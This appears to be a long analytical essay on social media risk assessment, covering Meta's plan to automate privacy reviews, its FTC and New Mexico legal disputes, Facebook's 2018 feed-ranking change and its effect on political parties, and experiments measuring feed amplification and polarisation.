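NPR then obtained internal documents about a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an "instant decision" from an AI system, listing the risks and the requirements the team had to meet. The team would confirm before launch that it had met them. People would no longer review projects by default. They would still review some, such as those with new kinds of risk, but the product team would decide whether to request a review. Meta was also considering automating reviews of youth risk, AI safety and integrity, which includes the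 spread of falsehoods.

NPR quoted Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, as saying that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts. He said the company judges them partly on how fast they launch products, and not mainly on privacy. Some earlier self-assessments, he said, had turned into "box-checking exercises" that missed significant risks. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more favourable to AI and thought a company that wants both speed and quality will need more of it, as long as people check its work.

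Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, kept human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, the main association for privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said the system applied rules that people had written in advance, such as rules on when a product must delete data. Anything the system flagged or the rules did not cover would go to a person.

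The two accounts are closer than they sound, because in both an automated system answers most teams without a human looking at the individual project. Sherman is right that somebody decided the rule, and that may be enough for data deletion, where the answer rarely depends on the details. If the 2023 volume of 1,200 reviews a month held, automating 90% would leave about 120 for people, who could then spend enough time on each. Many of the 1,200 were presumably trivial.

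The plan depends on sorting the changes correctly, and the sorting starts from answers written by a team that wants to launch. This is a particular problem for political effects, because an engineer can alter what millions of people see by changing the weight of signals the company already collects, as Facebook did in its 2018 ranking change. The team would have no new data to report on a questionnaire about personal data, so the change would look low-risk. The rules only cover harms that their writers thought of, and part of the integrity reviewers' job was to identify others.

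EU users are in a different position because, according to an internal announcement reported by NPR, decisions and oversight for products and user data in the EU would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland, where the GDPR and the Digital Services Act apply. This arrangement settles who is responsible but does not guarantee that a person will review each change.

Meta has since extended the approach. Protti (2026), the executive in charge of privacy and compliance for Meta's products, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI was now at the core of the programme, where it identifies relevant legal requirements, prefills documentation and looks for problems during development. He presented this as support for expert judgement. AI could well catch problems that a tired reviewer would miss. The prefilled documents are a risk, however, because the FTC's order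 requires Meta to give its reasons for rejecting a safeguard, and software can supply a plausible reason for a choice that nobody at the company considered.

The order doesn't explicitly require a human to conduct the review, so automation does not obviously breach it. It is up to the assessor and the FTC to decide whether automated reviews are good enough.

### Who can change the order

In May 2023, two years before the automation plan became public, the FTC tried to tighten the order. Its *Order to Show Cause* proposed barring Meta from releasing new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied and had no material gaps. The proposal would also have barred Meta from making money from the data of users under 18.

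The proposed pause would have let the assessor, who until then had only written reports, block every launch at the company. This is a stronger power than any in the GDPR, under which an authority bans one kind of processing at a time. It would also have been a blunt power, because a gap in employee training that the assessor thought material could have held up an unrelated security feature.

The FTC relied mainly on the first report by the assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, which covered October 2020 to April 2021. Protiviti found that the main elements of the programme were in place but that gaps and weaknesses required substantial further work. The FTC also cited two older failures. Coding errors had let children on Messenger Kids, an app for under-13s, talk to contacts their parents had not approved, and some apps had kept receiving people's data after Facebook said it would cut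 them off.

Meta called the move "a political stunt". It said that the report covered only the first six months of a 20-year agreement, that Protiviti had found the programme "appropriately comprehensive", and that the company had found, fixed and disclosed the errors itself. Outsiders cannot read the full report that both sides were quoting. The FTC blacked out its findings on the privacy review in the public version of its own document, so nobody outside Meta, Protiviti and the government knows whether the reviews worked in 2021.

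The argument then moved from Meta's conduct to the FTC's powers. In its formal response, Meta (2024) argued that the agency could not rewrite a settlement without the company's consent, and that only the court that approved it had jurisdiction. The FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025) took up such objections. In November 2026, a lawyer for Meta was still telling a federal judge in Washington that his court, not the FTC, controls the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

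Meta reasonably argues that a company has less reason to sign a settlement if the FTC can impose harsher terms three years later. But the order has to last until 2040, and it was written when people did the reviews. If Meta wins, the FTC can still enforce the existing terms, but it would need the agreement of Meta or a judge to adapt them.

### New Mexico's 25 billion dollar ruling

American states can enforce their own consumer protection laws, and New Mexico sued Facebook in 2021. In August 2026, most other states gave up their claims over Cambridge Analytica as part of a roughly $17 billion settlement that mainly concerned child safety, and New Mexico went to trial alone.

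On 25 September 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Facebook had deceived the public about how it protected users' data and about its investigation of other app developers after the scandal. Schuettler (2026), in *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, reported over 43 million violations of state law, with a maximum penalty of $5,000 each, or more than $200 billion in total. Judge Francis Mathew reduced the sum to $25 billion in October, according to Smalley (2026), in *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*. The reduced penalty is five times the federal one and about $12,000 for each resident of the state. Meta plans to appeal.

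The judge's reasoning is directly relevant to impact assessments. He found that Facebook continued to make public promises about data, misinformation and hate speech after its own employees and researchers had concluded that it could not keep them. It had also promised to investigate apps thoroughly while knowing that its records were too poor to do so. The penalty was so large partly because what the company told the public differed from what it knew internally.

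Reports differ on how much the verdict covered beyond privacy. Schuettler wrote that the state failed to prove that Facebook made false claims about removing harmful content. Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds* included hate speech and misinformation among the subjects of 26 wilful falsehoods. If a finding on misinformation survives the appeal, a state could use deception law against a platform that knowingly breaks a promise to protect an election, though the law still wouldn't apply to a platform that promised nothing. Meta's chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech".

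### Influence or paperwork

Legal scholars had been arguing over reviews like Meta's for years before the automation plan. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed nine chief privacy officers regarded as leaders in their field. The officers said that America's patchy privacy law helped them. The FTC could punish anything "unfair or deceptive", and nobody could predict exactly what that would come to cover, so executives needed someone to judge what customers would tolerate and included that person in product decisions. New laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches also helped. In *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), which added four European countries, Bamberger and Mulligan found privacy officers with similar influence in Germany, but more separation between compliance staff and product design in France and Spain.

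Facebook's record between 2012 and 2018 is hard to reconcile with this theory. The company faced the same vague standard as everyone else, plus an FTC order, and still shared friends' data. The big change came after a specific penalty and a specific procedure, and Protti dated the turning point to the summer of 2019. Bamberger and Mulligan could answer that the $5 billion penalty was itself an example of uncertainty, since few people expected so large a sum. They had also interviewed privacy officers with a reputation for doing the job well, so their findings show what an officer can achieve more than what one usually does.

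Ari Waldman was more pessimistic in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and the book *Industry Unbound* (2021), which draw on interviews inside technology companies. He built on the work of the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that employers responded to vague laws against discrimination with policies, offices and training courses, which judges gradually came to accept as proof of compliance. Waldman argues that privacy compliance staff similarly turn a broad legal duty into forms and checklists designed to protect the company, and that regulators then accept these as evidence that it has complied.

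The 2012 order fits his account well, because Facebook had a privacy programme and a clean report from its assessor while app developers were taking users' data. The 2025 questionnaire also fits, given Krieger's remark about box-checking. The years in between fit less well. In 2023 the FTC did not accept Meta's documents as proof, and it used the assessor's report against the company. If the privacy reviews had been empty paperwork, Meta would have had little reason to complain that they were too risk-averse or to reduce reviewers' power to delay launches.

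Andrew Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) predicts how companies will respond to laws requiring these assessments, though few such laws existed yet. Selbst thinks the laws should make companies reduce harm before they build a system and produce records from which regulators can learn. Only the company knows its system well enough to assess it, so it will always have discretion, and he expects it to use that discretion to protect profits and avoid liability. He therefore doubts that assessments will prevent much harm in the short term. He is more hopeful about the records, which can be useful even if companies comply imperfectly, and he thinks that writing them regularly may slowly change how engineers work.

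Meta's record supports the first half of this. The company kept its discretion over what counted as a risk, and used it to speed up launches when its leaders wanted that. The second half has less support so far. Six years of Privacy Review Statements should be a valuable record of what a platform considered and rejected, but the FTC sees the quarterly reports only if it asks, and nobody else outside the assessor's office sees them. Outsiders learned more from the New Mexico trial, and companies may conclude from it that writing less is safer.

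The order limits the temptation to leave privacy concerns unrecorded. For 20 years Meta must create certain records and keep each one for five years, including any documents that "contradict, qualify, or call into question" its compliance. Outside the EU, no equivalent rule requires Meta to record an employee's suspicion that a change to the feed will mislead voters, and after the New Mexico ruling its lawyers have good reason to prefer that employees not put such suspicions in writing.

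## Facebook's 2018 feed change and its effect on political parties

Facebook employees put such suspicions in writing after the company changed its feed ranking in January 2018. No rule had required anyone to consider the political effects beforehand, and even the GDPR and the FTC's privacy reviews had not yet taken effect.

Frances Haugen, a data scientist who joined Facebook in 2019 and worked on election risks, revealed to the public what the employees had written. According to CBS News' *Whistleblower*, she secretly copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research before leaving in May 2021. Her lawyers sent complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, arguing that Facebook had misled investors.

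### How the new ranking scored a post

Mosseri (2018), the head of Facebook's News Feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*. The feed would show more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and businesses, and it would favour posts that started conversations. Mark Zuckerberg said that passively reading and watching was worse for people's well-being than interacting with each other. He expected people to spend less time on the site because of the change.

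Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change, which it did not publicize. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on the Haugen documents, reported that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and that staff feared users might eventually leave. The two reasons are compatible, since people will probably stop using an app that makes them miserable.

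Facebook called its new target "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) and measured it in points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points based on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

Suppose a party publishes two posts, one explaining its childcare policy and one attacking a rival. Many people like the childcare post and move on. Fewer people respond to the attack, but they argue about it. Leaving out the multipliers, the points would be:

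| | Points each | Childcare post | Attack post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 ("love") | 50 ("angry") |
| Significant comments | 30 | 5 | 40 |
| Total points | | 500 | 1,500 |

The attack post gets fewer than half as many responses but three times the points. It would score the same even if all 40 of its comments came from people telling the party to be ashamed of itself, because the formula counts hostile and friendly comments equally.

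Because the feed ranked a post before a user responded to it, the software estimated how likely each response was. With these values, a 2% chance of a significant comment counted as much as a 60% chance of a like. An additional component, "downstream MSI", raised a post's ranking if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again.

By Facebook's own measures, the change mostly worked. Tests in August 2018 showed it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users, while time on the site declined as predicted. According to one memo, content shared by close connections was more trustworthy and meaningful to users. But when data scientists surveyed users that summer, many felt their feeds had got worse.

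### What the parties told Facebook

In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported on a trip to the European Union, where they had met party staff. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the algorithm change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". The researchers had heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

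Some parties said the change, which was meant to bring relatives closer together, affected their policies as well as their tone. In a passage that CBS News quoted, the researchers wrote that parties felt the change was leading them "into more extreme policy positions".

Parties have a motive to blame Facebook for their own negativity, so their complaints need checking against what they posted. The analytics firm Sotrender examined the official pages of Poland's main parties for a Washington Post article that Stars and Stripes (2021) reprinted. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to get large numbers of shares, whereas earlier a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well. This supports the parties' account that they had an incentive to post negative content.

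The firm's data give less support to the claim that the change made parties more negative. Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power and went into opposition. Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. But the analysis left out unofficial pages, where much of the fighting took place, and nobody has identified the party that reported the 80% figure. The evidence that the ranking rewarded attacks is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that it caused parties to attack more comes largely from the parties themselves.

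The far-right Confederation, formed in late 2018, did not object to the ranking. Its social media chief, Tomasz Grabarczyk, called it a "hate algorithm" and said his party was good at emotional messages. The party won 7% of the vote in 2019, and he attributed about 70% of that result to Facebook. His figure was a guess, and the party also had unusually young and active supporters.

In Spain, insults and threats on public pages about political and social debate rose by 43% over 15 months, according to research that Hagey and Horwitz cite. The period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have made people angrier however Facebook ranked posts.

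An American study by Kevin Reuning and his co-authors had a better comparison because it tracked local party pages on both Facebook and Twitter, and Twitter had not made the change. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that engagement with Republican pages jumped on Facebook by the autumn of 2018 but not on Twitter. The researchers thought the change might have doubled the shares of local Republican posts relative to Democratic ones, but Reuning stressed that they could not say what caused the jump without access to the algorithm. Republican leaders had met Facebook executives in June 2018 to complain about the change, which they thought was aimed against them.

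### Proposals to reduce the effect

Facebook's data scientists worked on the problem throughout 2019 and 2020. The easiest remedy was to change how many points the emoji reactions were worth. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, found that Facebook had cut all reactions to four points in 2018 but still gave anger the same weight as love. In 2019 its researchers found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or abuse. From July of that year staff proposed lowering the value of the angry reaction. Management rejected a worldwide version of the change at the last minute, and a staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out".

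The objection had some merit. Some employees argued that anger is a basic human emotion and that protest movements against corrupt governments may depend on it. Others worried about treating legal parties differently. In an internal discussion about extreme parties, one employee was uncomfortable calling some parties "less worthy of distribution", and another answered that Facebook should still question which kinds of message its design amplified. The second employee seems right, because giving an angry reaction five times the value of a like was never neutral.

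In September 2020 Facebook cut the value of the angry reaction to zero. It had held off for 14 months to avoid a drop in user activity, but activity did not fall after the change, and users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content.

The cut probably did much less to improve political debate than to reduce misinformation. In the example above, if comments kept their 30 points, the attack post would still score 1,250 points against 470 for the childcare post, because Facebook raised "love" only to two. Demoting the attack post, as Facebook did with content it suspected of being harmful, would also have helped little. A demotion could halve its original score of 1,500, which would still leave it above the childcare post's 500. In 2019, a Facebook employee found that a few real posts had scores as high as a billion, so halving them achieved nothing.

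Another proposal, aimed at reshares, was to reduce downstream MSI for political and health content. According to Hagey and Horwitz, early tests showed that this slowed the spread of falsehoods, and Facebook made the change in the spring of 2020. Facebook dates the start for political content to late 2019. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that he was willing to test the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

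Zuckerberg's condition that a remedy not affect MSI made a broader fix very unlikely. The complaint was that MSI counted quarrels as meaningful interaction, so a measure that reduced quarrels would normally reduce MSI.

Facebook dropped other proposals out of fear of politicians. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, includes an internal post from August 2019 about a plan to favour news sources that users rated as trustworthy. To avoid accusations of "perceived anti-conservative bias", Facebook decided not to reduce the reach of low-quality news. The company had earlier denied withholding feed changes because of their effect on any one party, and it declined to comment on the discrepancy.

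### Facebook's answer

Facebook said publicly that it had made the change for users' well-being and that polarisation has other causes. Nick Clegg, then its vice president for global affairs, made this case to employees in the memo *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, written days before Haugen appeared on television. He pointed out that polarisation in the United States began rising decades before social media, and that it had fallen in several countries with heavy social media use. False and divisive posts also circulate on messaging apps that do not rank posts.

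These are good arguments against the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation, but the European parties had claimed only that the ranking rewarded attacks and that they had responded. Polarisation could fall in a country for other reasons while its parties' posts got nastier. Clegg conceded that the change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views, but he did not mention the parties.

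Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, also denied that the company ignored inconvenient research. He wrote that some ideas from researchers involve trade-offs that are worse than the problem. This is surely true of some ideas, but it fits poorly with the case of the angry reaction, where Facebook's own data showed no loss of activity. Outsiders could not judge the other cases because Facebook had not published the research.

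Facebook's public statements while it held the findings are harder to defend. Its *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020) listed the 2018 change among the company's efforts to reduce the divisive news people see. Facebook's researchers had reported more than a year earlier that parties blamed the change for their own attacks. The 2026 New Mexico ruling penalised a similar gap between internal knowledge and public promises, though on other subjects.

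### Emergency measures for the 2020 election

Facebook prepared a set of temporary restrictions for the US presidential election of November 2020, which staff called "break the glass" measures. *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* (Rosen, 2021), written by the company's vice president for integrity, gives two examples. Facebook limited the spread of live videos that its software predicted were about the election, and it lowered the level of confidence the software needed to remove a post automatically for breaking the rules.

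Clegg compared the measures to closing all of a town's roads because of a threat in one neighbourhood, since they also restricted a great deal of harmless content. Investigators for the House of Representatives committee on the attack of 6 January 2021 viewed them more favourably. Their staff draft, *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), described the measures as backed by research and neutral between viewpoints, and said that some of Facebook's leaders had hoped to make them permanent.

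After the election, Facebook began switching off the measures. It rolled back as many as 22 at some point, according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Rosen said the company had watched signals such as spikes in user-reported posts and withdrew measures as those signals returned to normal. Many stayed in place until the inauguration, and Facebook permanently stopped recommending political groups.

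Meanwhile the "Stop the Steal" movement, which falsely claimed that Donald Trump had won, was organising in Facebook groups. According to the committee's staff, almost all of the fastest-growing groups on the site after the election belonged to it. Facebook later concluded, in an analysis quoted by Fortune (2021), that an early focus on individual violations had made the company miss "the harm in the broader network". This seriously weakens Rosen's account, because a count of reported posts measures individual violations. The signals could have returned to normal while the movement was still growing.

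On 6 January Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, and Facebook hurriedly reinstated several restrictions. One of them capped the weight of live video, which had gone as high as 600 times that of a like, at 60 times. Nobody can tell whether keeping the measures would have made a difference. Rosen called it absurd to blame the attack on their removal, and the committee's staff thought that weak policies and poor enforcement mattered more than recommendation algorithms. They also found that Facebook had rejected senior staff's advice to study false claims about the election because doing so would "only create momentum and expectation for action".

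Former investigators, writing in Just Security, found little direct evidence that platforms resisted bold measures for financial reasons. Advocates of such measures at the platforms met political resistance more often than openly financial objections. In the argument over reshares, by contrast, Zuckerberg explicitly protected a product metric. A law that only changed the financial incentives would therefore address only part of the problem.

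### The end of two teams

Facebook's civic integrity team had about 300 people when the company broke it up in December 2020, according to Fortune. Haugen, a member of the team, took the decision to mean that the election had passed without riots and the team was no longer needed. She said she stopped trusting the company to spend what was necessary at that point.

Moving the members to other units did not necessarily mean abandoning the work, and specialists placed inside product teams can sometimes influence a design earlier. But the move eliminated a unit with its own leadership whose main task was elections, while a losing candidate was still disputing the result.

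The responsible innovation team was much smaller, with roughly two dozen engineers, ethicists and other specialists who advised product teams on the possible harms of new features. Jeff Horwitz reported in The Wall Street Journal in September 2022 that Meta had disbanded it. The company said that most members would continue similar work elsewhere. Like the integrity reviews, the team had no legal backing.

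### Political content reduced and restored

In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president of engineering responsible for ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. Staff had made a similar argument since 2019.

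The later changes had a large side effect on journalism. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) tested whether the fall in reactions to news had another cause, such as news organisations posting less or users losing interest in Facebook generally, and attributed the decline to the algorithm. Reducing all political content is a crude remedy for a formula that rewarded attacks, since it also reduces the reach of careful reporting.

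In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global policy, announced that the company would treat political posts from accounts people follow more like other posts. Facebook thus chose to reward political argument more in 2018, to reward it less in 2021, and to begin restoring the reach of political posts in 2025.

### What an assessment before launch could have found

A competent assessor could have predicted the first effect, that divisive posts would rise in the feed. Facebook already had records of how users had responded to posts in 2017. Its engineers could have rescored a sample of old political posts with the new values and seen which ones gained, without experimenting on users. The company had made a similar forecast for publishers, whom Mosseri warned to expect less traffic.

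According to Merrill and Oremus, a Facebook employee also warned that favouring "controversial" posts could inadvertently encourage spam and abuse, and a colleague replied, "It's possible." An impact assessment would have required someone to follow up on the warning.

The parties' response was harder to predict, and the usual test, which compares users who get the new ranking with a holdback group who don't, would have missed much of it. Facebook seems to have kept such a group, since *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists a document titled "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout". The comparison would show how the new ranking reordered posts. But a party writes the same posts for everybody, so once it turns to attacks, users in the holdback group see them too, and the difference between the groups understates the harm.

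To detect such a change, Facebook would have had to introduce the ranking in some countries before others and compare how parties wrote in each. Even then, an event like the Catalan crisis could have distorted the result. Facebook could more easily have shown the new values to a few party social media managers and asked what they would do. Party managers had no trouble explaining their response to Facebook's researchers in 2019.

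The researchers' report was in effect the missing impact assessment, written 15 months after the feed change. It identified the harm, described the mechanism and suggested remedies, but it had no readers outside the company. Poland voted in European elections the following month and in a parliamentary election that October. Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament who was working on transparency rules, called it "startling" that Facebook had never disclosed what the parties told it.

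## Experiments on social media feeds: measuring political distortion

The party staff who complained to Facebook in 2019 could explain why they had started attacking each other more, but they couldn't say how many voters saw the attacks or whether seeing them changed anyone's mind. Experiments can answer part of this, and researchers have run large ones on Twitter (now X), Facebook and Instagram. The results suggest that an assessor can measure quite precisely what a feed shows people, but can measure its effect on their opinions only roughly and can hardly measure its effect on their votes.

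### Exposure, attitudes and behaviour

Exposure means who sees what, for example the share of users who come across a party's posts in a given week. Platforms already have most of the records for measuring this because they need them to rank posts.

Measuring attitudes takes more effort because researchers have to survey people. Most of the studies measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). The wider the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one, the more polarised they are. A few studies also ask about policies and current events, and these answers can change when the thermometer ratings do not.

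Behaviour here means whether people vote and which party they choose. American researchers can check turnout against public records, as they did for Facebook's election reminders. Ballots are secret, so researchers have to rely on what people tell them about which party they voted for.

A feed can greatly change what people see without changing their attitudes, so an assessor who measures only exposure may raise a false alarm. Detecting changed votes requires enormous samples, so an assessor who waits for that evidence will almost never raise an alarm.

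### A ranking change, worked through

Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, defined a measure of exposure that later researchers have adapted. They start from reach, the number of users who encounter at least one post from a given set in a given period. A post counts as encountered if half of it stays on the screen for half a second. Amplification compares the reach of the same posts in two randomly chosen groups, one with the ranking under test and one without it:

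Amplification = (share of the treatment group reached ÷ share of the holdback group reached) − 1

An amplification of 0% means that both groups were equally likely to see the posts. At 50%, users with the new ranking were 50% more likely to see them, and a negative figure means they were less likely to.

Suppose a platform has 10 million adult users in some country and plans to rank a post higher if the user's friends have commented on it. It gives the new ranking to 9.9 million users and leaves a random holdback group of 100,000 on the old one. After a week it counts how many people in each group have seen at least one post by a politician from each of the two main parties.

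| | Reach under old ranking | Reach under new ranking | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 12% | 18% | 50% |
| Party B | 10% | 11% | 10% |

Both parties reach more people than they would have under the old ranking, but Party A gains about 594,000 and Party B only 99,000. Chance has little effect with groups this large, and Party A's true amplification very probably lies between 48% and 53%. The platform could know this within a week of starting the test, but it would not know the cause. The engineers may not have intended to help Party A, whose supporters may simply comment more.

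Next the assessor wants to know whether the change made people more hostile to the other party. The effects in this field are small, and researchers usually express them in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. As a rule of thumb, an experiment with two equal groups needs about

n = 16 ÷ d²

people in each group, where d is the smallest effect it should detect, in standard deviations. This gives it a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of that size. For an effect of 0.03, n is about 17,800. If one user in ten answers a survey, the platform would have to invite 178,000 people from the holdback group, which has only 100,000.

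Effects on turnout are even harder to detect. If 60% of people normally vote, detecting a change of 0.3 percentage points takes about 430,000 people in each group. A very large treatment group partly compensates for a small control group, but with 100,000 people in the control group, the platform could reliably detect only effects of 0.44 points or more, which is 44,000 votes among 10 million users. A change that brought 30,000 extra people to the polls would have only about an even chance of being detected, even if the platform had matched every user to a voting record.

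The obvious remedy is a bigger holdback group. Companies dislike this because it denies more users what the companies see as an improvement. Facebook withheld its 2012 election reminder from only 1% of users for a similar reason, and Twitter also chose a 1% holdback group.

### Twitter's seven-country study

When Twitter introduced a personalised feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users worldwide on the old one, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. In 2020 that group still included nearly 2 million daily active accounts. Huszár and his co-authors, a team led from inside the company, compared it with a sample of users who had the personalised feed. They looked at posts from 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries between April and August 2020, counting only users in each legislator's own country.

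The ranked feed increased the reach of every major party. In Canada, the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, France and Spain, it amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada (43% amplification for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives) and the United Kingdom (112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives). In Germany the difference could have been due to chance. The pattern was similar with top government officials excluded, and governing parties had no consistent advantage over the opposition.

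Huszár and colleagues found no evidence that the algorithm favoured extremists. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less from it than moderate parties in the same country.

The party advantage disappeared when the researchers compared politicians one at a time. Individual politicians' gains in reach ranged from below zero to 400%, and party did not predict them. Both results can be true because audiences overlap. If a party's ten best-known members all gain reach among the same loyal supporters, each member's figure goes up but the party reaches hardly anyone new. An assessor therefore has to decide whether to measure fairness to candidates or how many voters hear from a party, because the choice can reverse the answer.

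A similar problem came up with news, where the results depended on which of two published sets of ratings the researchers used to sort American outlets by political leaning. With one set, the feed amplified strongly partisan sources on both sides more than centrist ones, and the right slightly more than the left. With the other, it amplified the partisan left clearly less than any other category. The researchers declined to say which ratings were better.

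The design has two flaws that are hard to avoid. The algorithm influenced what other users shared, and people in the holdback group still saw those posts, so the groups were never fully separate, which is why the researchers think the true effects were probably larger than the ones they measured. Twitter was also using the differences between the groups to improve the ranking, so the algorithm being tested kept changing. The researchers couldn't explain the advantage for the right, though the parties may have used Twitter differently, and they did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

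### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* describes how Meta and a group of outside academics recruited nearly 200,000 volunteers through invitations in their feeds and surveyed them five times between August and December 2020. The best-known of the experiments, which Andrew Guess and his co-authors published in Science in 2023, moved a random group of users to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

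People on the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, according to Inquirer Technology's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds*. Their measured attitudes did not detectably change, and Jennifer Pan, one of the researchers, concluded that the chronological feed was "no silver bullet".

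Two companion experiments had similar results. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut the posts that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Users saw less uncivil language, but their attitudes did not change on any of eight measures, including affective polarisation and belief in false claims. The other experiment removed reshared posts from the feed, which left polarisation unchanged and slightly reduced users' knowledge of the news.

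News coverage tended to report that algorithms had no effect on polarisation. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) objected that the experiments had ruled out only effects larger than about 0.03 standard deviations, measured after an average of a month and a half. He complained that the papers' titles and abstracts left out that number, and that nobody explained why an effect below it should count as small.

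The comparison group's feed also changed during the experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency "break the glass" changes to the ordinary feed around the election, which the 2023 article did not report. That article had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during the emergency period. Readers could easily have credited Facebook's normal algorithm with a reduction caused by its temporary settings.

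Guess and his co-authors acknowledged in their article that the results might have been different if they had compared Facebook's usual ranking with some system other than the chronological feed. That is a fair warning against generalising from the chronological feed to every alternative. It does not answer the complaint about disclosure, because a reader would not have guessed from it that the usual ranking had itself changed halfway through the experiment.

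If the two percentages measured the same thing, the normal algorithm would still have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, so the objection would halve the algorithm's advantage without reversing it. This is a rough estimate, since the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, one by the reputation of news outlets and the other by users' records of breaking the rules. Bagchi and colleagues also thought a wave of false claims after the election might have hidden part of the emergency measures' effect.

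### Moving hostile posts from outside the platform

Reordering all posts is an imprecise way to test whether feeds make people hostile, because most posts have nothing to do with politics. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested the effect of hostile political posts directly, without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 American X users to install a browser extension that rearranged each person's feed before it appeared on the screen.

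A language model scored every political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence or for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of the signs made up about a tenth of the average feed. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next week, it moved these posts far down the feed for some participants and inserted extra ones for others. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

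People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than their controls did, and people who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each shift to about three years of the usual rise in American partisan hostility. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while reading the calmer feed, but this emotional effect had worn off by the final survey.

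Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could plausibly be anywhere between 0.15 and 4.06 degrees. The treatment was also drastic, removing about 91% of hostile posts from view. But three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Their time on the site and their rates of liking and resharing posts did not change significantly.

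Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same technique in a much larger and longer study, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might reduce hostility, then tested three of the entries and two algorithms of their own on 9,386 people using Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. One algorithm promoted compassionate or curious posts and demoted insults. Another added stories from 95 credible news sources across the political spectrum.

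On average, the algorithms reduced the polarisation index by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the thermometer gap by 1.5 degrees. Participants felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. The two algorithms just described had the clearest effects, of slightly more than 0.04 standard deviations each. Neither support for partisan violence nor knowledge of the news changed, even among people who had extra news in their feeds.

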